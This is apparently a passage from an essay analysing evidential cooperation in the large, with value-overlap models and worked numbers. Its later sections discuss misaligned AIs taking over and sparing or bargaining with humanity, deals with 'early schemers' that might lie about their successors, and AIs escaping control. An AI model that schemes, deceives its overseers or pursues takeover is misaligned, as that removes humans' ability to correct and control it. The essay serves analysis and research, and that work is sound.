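Let v(i) be the overlap between our values and those of civilisation i, meaning how much we care about a benefit to its values compared with an equal benefit to our own. An overlap of 1 means that we care equally about both, and an overlap of 0 means that we don't care about its values at all. With N civilisations, the average overlap is

f = (v(1) + v(2) + … + v(N)) / N.

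Without ECL, a unit of benefit to a random civilisation is worth f to us, so we should help ourselves whenever x is more than f.

Let c(i) be our influence on civilisation i, which is zero if that civilisation has no analogous action. Finnveden assumes that any analogous action has the same form as ours, so the civilisation either benefits its own values by x units or a random civilisation's values by 1 unit.

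If we help ourselves, each civilisation becomes more likely by c(i) to help itself, which is worth x × v(i) to us. If we help a random civilisation, each becomes more likely by c(i) to do the same, which is worth f to us. Adding these up over all the civilisations, we should help others if

f × Σ c(i) > x × Σ c(i)v(i).

The break-even value of x has gone from f to f × Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i). So ECL multiplies the worth of broad benefits by

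Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i) = 1 + Σ c(i)(1 − v(i)) / Σ c(i)v(i).

The fraction on the right is our total influence on values we don't share divided by our total influence on values we do share. If we could influence only civilisations with exactly our values, the fraction would be zero and ECL would change nothing.

To put numbers in, it helps to separate how common our values are from how strongly we correlate with those who hold them. Let a be our average influence on civilisations, weighted by how much their values overlap with ours, and let b be the average weighted by how much they don't. The factor is then

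1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f.

Finnveden thinks there is a one-third chance that his values will turn out to be fairly simple, such as wanting pleasure wherever it occurs. If so, he guesses that a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values want the same thing. Otherwise, his values are complex and depend on accidents of human evolution, and he would care about benefits to evolved aliens 10% as much as about benefits to his own values. That gives f = 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 10%, or about 18%. He has very little idea what b/a is, but supposes that it is one third, which makes the factor about 2.5.

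For example, suppose that 180,000 of a million civilisations share our values completely and the rest don't share them at all. We have an influence of 0.03 on each of the first group and 0.01 on each of the second. If we help ourselves, we can expect 5,400 additional civilisations with our values to do the same, worth 5,400x to us. If we help a random civilisation, we can expect those 5,400 and another 8,200 with other values to do the same. Of the 13,600 units of benefit they produce, 18%, or 2,448, go to our values. So we should help others if x is below about 0.45, compared with 0.18 without ECL.

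The same formula applies to the earlier model, in which each of a million agents could either keep $1 or spread $3 over everyone's values. In that model, f was 1%, b/a was one half and x was one third. Cooperating was the better choice because x was below its break-even value of about 0.5.

### How the factor depends on the guesses

Finnveden calls his numbers terrible and suspects that more thought would lead him to a factor between 1.5 and 10. The table shows the factor for other inputs.

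| Average overlap (f) | b/a = 1/10 | b/a = 1/3 | b/a = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10.9 | 34 | 100 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 7.3 | 20 |
| 18% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

With an overlap of 18%, the factor can't exceed 5.6 unless we correlate more with civilisations that don't share our values than with those that do. For the factor to reach 10 with b/a still at one third, the overlap would have to be under 4%. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, b/a might be as low as 1/50, which would make the factor only 1.09.

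The very large factors at the top of the table are a little misleading because they multiply a very small number. With ECL, a unit of benefit to a random civilisation is worth f + (1 − f) × b/a to us. If b/a is one third, this is 0.34 for someone with an overlap of 1% and 0.67 for someone with an overlap of 50%. The first person's concern for aliens has risen 34-fold but is still only about half of the second person's. Finnveden notes that ECL makes little difference here to people who already care a lot about alien values, but could greatly change the views of people who hardly care about them.

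Using the formula also requires less knowledge of other civilisations than it seems to. Civilisations that care only about their own surroundings have no reason to engage in ECL, so our influence on them is zero and they drop out of both sums. If half of all civilisations are like this, and benefits to them are worth nothing to us, then a unit of benefit to a random civilisation is worth half as much as before, both with and without ECL, so the factor remains 2.5.

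The assumption about analogous actions is harder to defend. Finnveden calls it "a bit shaky" but good enough for a first attempt. He is considering a choice between putting slightly more effort into giving AI systems our values and into making them cooperative with distant civilisations. Another civilisation might face the same choice with a similar x, or a very different choice between broad and narrow benefits that calls for a similar calculation. If its x is 0.8, it will help itself whether or not it accepts ECL, so it can be left out of the calculation too. The assumption is a bigger problem if civilisations misjudge x in their own favour, because our honest estimate is then poor evidence about theirs.

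The model covers only civilisations broadly like ours, in which evolved creatures come first and may then design other minds. Finnveden admits that the universe may contain much stranger agents. If we and they hardly affect each other's values, leaving them out makes no difference. But if most of the good we could do by influencing AI systems would go to such agents, his calculation would miss most of that good.

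### People before advanced AI, and AI systems elsewhere

The harder case is cooperation between misaligned AI systems, whose values are very different from what their makers intended, and people who haven't yet built advanced AI. If distant aliens build an AI that shares their values, helping it is a way of helping those aliens, so this case doesn't need separate treatment.

An AI system that controls a world could spare its makers. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden imagines one leaving humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. It would do this because distant agents want civilisations like ours to survive, and because its sparing us is evidence that some of those agents are promoting its values. People could likewise help distant misaligned AIs by building AI systems so that any that turn out misaligned are more likely to pursue goals those distant AIs approve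 of.

Whether these favours are large enough depends on the trade condition. Suppose an AI gives up one solar system to save its makers, and distant people value this as much as having 1,000 solar systems devoted to their other goals. Suppose also that for every solar system's worth of value people give up to shape their AI, distant AIs gain half a solar system's worth by their own standards. The combined leverage is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. A deal is then possible even if each side has only a twentieth as much influence on the other as on its own members, since 500/(20 × 20) = 1.25, which is more than 1.

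But if people valued the survival of a distant civilisation no more than one solar system used for their other goals, the combined leverage would be 0.5, and no deal would be possible as long as influence is stronger within each side than between them. So the deal depends on somebody placing special value on saving civilisations like ours, wherever they are in the universe. Finnveden points out the same requirement. It isn't enough for people to want their own civilisation to survive, because an AI in another galaxy can't affect that.

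It is also unclear how people could keep their side of the bargain. Finnveden finds it very difficult to tell which changes to an AI's values would please distant AIs and which would do harm. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog mentions the possibility that misaligned AIs' values converge when the AIs reflect on them. This would make the task easier because people could try to satisfy one set of values instead of many, although they would still have to find out what those values were.

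The larger doubt is whether the choices are analogous at all. Finnveden thinks evolved aliens are probably more like us than AIs are, both in their minds and in the decisions they face. A misaligned AI may also lack universe-wide values or reject ECL, in which case our choice is no evidence of what it will do for us. The two tasks also have little in common. People would be adjusting a training process in the hope of influencing a system that might go wrong, while the AI would be deciding how to use resources it already controls.

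These tasks can match only at a fairly abstract level, such as following a procedure that looks for a joint policy. Even then, people would be using a crude version with guesses in place of most of the numbers, and the AI might be using a version that people couldn't understand. The earlier worry about rough and polished procedures is most serious here.

Differences in knowledge could also make the influence one-sided. An AI that has studied its makers' history, and perhaps modelled many other civilisations, may predict quite well what people at our stage do, so its choice would give it little further evidence about them. We know much less about AIs, so our choice might still be some evidence about theirs. But an agent has reason to help those who think they can influence it, and on these assumptions the AIs don't think they can influence us. We would have reason to help them only as part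 of a longer chain that leads back to us.

On the other hand, the case for ECL is much the same whatever an agent's values are, so an agent that accepts it has some reason to think very different agents do too. AI systems may also have learned to think about such questions partly from their makers. Finnveden considers it plausible that, on reflection, he would find cooperating with misaligned AIs as reasonable as cooperating with evolved civilisations, but for now he is more inclined to cooperate with evolved civilisations.

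Even if cooperation with AIs is worthwhile, it doesn't add much to the reasons for benefiting civilisations in general. Finnveden expects misaligned AIs to control about as many civilisations as evolved species do, or at least not many more. Suppose we add a million AI-run civilisations that don't share our values to the million in the earlier example. If our influence on each is 0.01, the same as on evolved civilisations with other values, the factor rises from 2.5 to 4.4. If it is 0.001, the factor rises only to 2.7. The factor would double only if we influenced AIs as much as we influence evolved civilisations on average, including those that share our values.

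### Which priorities would change

Finnveden's least exotic practical suggestions concern other people on Earth. Two groups who care about the very long-term future stand out because their different values give them different priorities. People with upside-focused values mainly want to bring about a very good future, while people with downside-focused values mainly want to prevent very bad outcomes, especially suffering. Some members of both groups already think about ECL in similar ways, which strengthens the case for correlation between them.

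Finnveden suggests that people in each group should help the other group when they can do a lot for it while giving up little, avoid seriously harming its values for their own benefit, and give somewhat more weight to what they are good at when choosing their work. He thinks his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, so he concludes he should care at least 10% as much about the other group's values as about his own. At exactly 10%, a favour would have to benefit the other group's values more than ten times as much as it set back his own.

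The same reasoning gives agents a reason not to fight over influence. Suppose supporters of factions A and B can each put a unit of effort into fighting for their own faction, which gives it 1 and takes 1 from the other, or into work that gives each faction 0.6. Without ECL, a supporter of A should fight.

Now suppose distant planets have equal numbers of A and B supporters, and that our supporter's influence on B's supporters is r times her influence on A's. For each additional A supporter who fights, r additional B supporters fight too, so fighting is worth 1 − r to her. Working for the common good is worth 0.6 + 0.6r, so she should stop fighting if r is above 0.25. Finnveden accepts the argument but doubts that it matters much in practice, because rivalries such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China aren't mainly about universe-wide values.

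ECL also slightly lowers the priority of preventing human extinction from causes other than AI, because aliens might settle some of the space that humans would have settled. Finnveden uses an old estimate of his that aliens would never reach about a third of the space that humans could reach first. He also assumes a one-third chance that intelligent life would not evolve again on Earth. On these figures, about a ninth of the space would stay empty, in expectation, if humanity died out.

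We can combine this with the value-overlap model. If we care about other civilisations' values 18% as much as our own, extinction reduces the value of that space by about 84%. With ECL, we care 45% as much, and the reduction is about 60%. So ECL lowers the value of preventing extinction by a little over a quarter, which fits Finnveden's judgement that ECL is unlikely to cut this value by more than half.

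He expects a similarly small reduction in the importance of preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. If an AI took over and pursued its own values, distant AIs might approve of the result. But that would give us reason to worry less only if the AI had universe-wide values and accepted ECL, and only if our choices were correlated with those of distant AIs. The two reductions also partly cancel out, because people who want to protect the long-term future mostly have to choose between these two problems.

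Finnveden also tentatively suggests giving extra weight to preventing suffering, though he says he has thought less about this than about his other suggestions. Some people have a complicated idea of a good future that few aliens would share, but think suffering is bad for reasons that many aliens might accept. Suppose ten times as many distant agents share their view of suffering as share their view of a good future, but the agents who share their view of suffering correlate with them half as strongly on average. The importance of preventing suffering, relative to bringing about their ideal future, then increases fivefold.

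### Proposals for building AI

Most of the proposals about AI are meant to benefit civilisations that an AI from Earth might meet or affect from a distance. Finnveden's estimate that ECL makes broad benefits 1.5 to 10 times as important applies to this kind of work. One is to avoid giving AI systems spiteful values or an unwillingness to compromise, so that a misaligned system will at least deal reasonably with others. Another is to prevent AI systems from making bad decisions early on, such as rushing into commitments to gain a better bargaining position. A third is to make them sympathetic to ECL itself.

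Some ECL researchers strongly favour making future AI systems more cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not the AIs share our values. Forethought's *Project Ideas*, a list of possible research projects, includes such work and defines better interactions as those that leave the other party better off by its own standards. The other party might be an alien civilisation or humanity. If misaligned AIs had escaped control and could plausibly take over, but people still had a reasonable chance of stopping them, both sides might gain from a settlement.

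Researchers differ about how urgent this is. Finnveden would let people in the future decide most questions about what humanity should eventually do, because they will know much more about what other civilisations value and will be deciding how to use enormous resources. He mainly wants to prevent mistakes that they couldn't undo, such as people making unwise commitments, or learning facts that destroy their influence before they understand what they are losing. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both the systems and humans are more competent.

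The Manifund funding proposal *Acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions* argues instead that people can't leave the work to future humans with AI assistance, because early choices may determine which decision theory later AI systems have. The proposed team would develop changes to AI training and try to get others to use them in the most advanced models. The proposal also warns that even an AI that shares our values could lose all of humanity's resources by handling acausal interactions badly.

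Both positions accept that early mistakes might be impossible to correct, but teaching AI systems about ECL now and keeping them away from the subject are opposite ways to avoid such mistakes. Finnveden's own worry about learning too much too early is a reason to be careful about teaching them now.

### Promises to AI systems

People might also want to bargain with AI systems on Earth. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers offers to misaligned AIs that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. An AI in that position may not have a very good alternative to a deal. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog worries that such an AI could lie about how dangerous its successor will be to get more than it deserves.

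There is a case for keeping such promises even without ECL, because later AI systems may learn what happened to earlier ones and will have little reason to accept an offer from people who break their word. ECL could add a reason to keep them when nobody would find out.

Suppose people end up in control of half of all civilisations and misaligned AIs in control of the other half, and each side has promised the other something in case it wins. By keeping the promise, the winner gives up 1 unit of value and the loser gains 3. If people win on Earth, they gain nothing from their local AI by keeping their promise, because it can no longer do anything for them. But keeping it may be evidence that winning AIs elsewhere keep theirs. If people's influence on those AIs is r times their influence on other people who have won, they gain 3r units for every unit they give up, so keeping the promise is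 worthwhile if r is more than one third. If r is a tenth, the promise must be worth more than 10 units to the loser.

Ordinary honesty doesn't count here, just as Alice's generous impulse didn't. If people keep a promise because of ECL, their choice is evidence mainly about agents who take ECL seriously and still have a promise to keep, and there may be few such AIs.

Breaking a promise might also make people less similar to civilisations that keep theirs, and so reduce their influence on those civilisations later. By the earlier argument about successors, an EDT agent today wouldn't care about this loss of influence in itself, because it doesn't want its later self to act on later correlations. It would care about what breaking the promise indicates about others now facing the same choice. So ECL seems to add something to the case for keeping promises to AI systems, but probably less than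 the ordinary reasons do.

### Whether anyone knows enough to act

Jim accepts ECL in theory but denies that it should change what people do. He says it can make a real difference to someone's priorities only if she has partners whose choices are linked to hers and whose values differ from hers. She must also be able to find out what those values are and how common each is among her partners, and combine them into a compromise or at least useful rules of thumb. Finally, she must be able to tell which actions would serve that compromise better than what she was going to do anyway.

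Jim focuses on knowledge of values. In his example, a young woman, also called Alice, wants to spend her career reducing the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. She learns about ECL and wonders whether to work towards a compromise between her values and her partners'. Jim thinks she should continue with her original plan unless she finds a good argument for changing it.

One such argument is that her partners probably have much the same values as all the agents in the universe who are willing to cooperate in this way, and we have some clues about those agents' values. Jim agrees that we have some clues and thinks Oesterheld defends this point well. But Jim's argument from shared origins implies that her partners are unlikely to be typical of such agents.

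A weaker version of the argument concerns only the partners who don't share Alice's values. Jim rejects this version for much the same reason. It also requires Alice to estimate how many of her partners have other values, and he knows of no workable way to do that.

Guessing is risky because there are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote the right thing. Jim quotes Joe Carlsmith, who strongly suspects that current efforts of this kind will look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them is correct. Oesterheld wrote that it seems impractical to work out what ECL implies about questions such as mass surveillance or the death penalty.

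Some actions don't require detailed knowledge of anyone's values. Finnveden thinks we can reasonably guess that aliens would prefer having more space to having less, and dealing with cooperative agents to dealing with agents prone to conflict. If so, an AI that looks for mutually beneficial bargains would be good for a wide range of civilisations, including Alice's partners, whoever they are. Gloor's cooperation heuristics don't require detailed knowledge of others' values either.

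In the value-overlap model, Alice can help a random civilisation without knowing which civilisations are her partners, because her action benefits partners and non-partners alike. But she does need to be right that it helps. Suppose it has a 70% chance of helping a random civilisation by 1 unit and a 30% chance of doing equal harm. The expected benefit is then only 0.4 units, which is worth about 0.18 to her with Finnveden's numbers. If she can benefit her own values by more than that, she should do so instead.

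Broad rules therefore answer Jim's objection about values fairly well, if Alice chooses actions that few civilisations would object to. They don't answer his other objection, because she still has to estimate b/a to know how much weight to give such actions. Population size cancels out of the factor, as it did in the trade condition, so an enormous number of partners doesn't support Jim's concession that the gains might be large even if very few of them have different values. If her total influence on values she doesn't share is a hundredth of her influence on values she does share, the factor is 1.01, however many civilisations there are.
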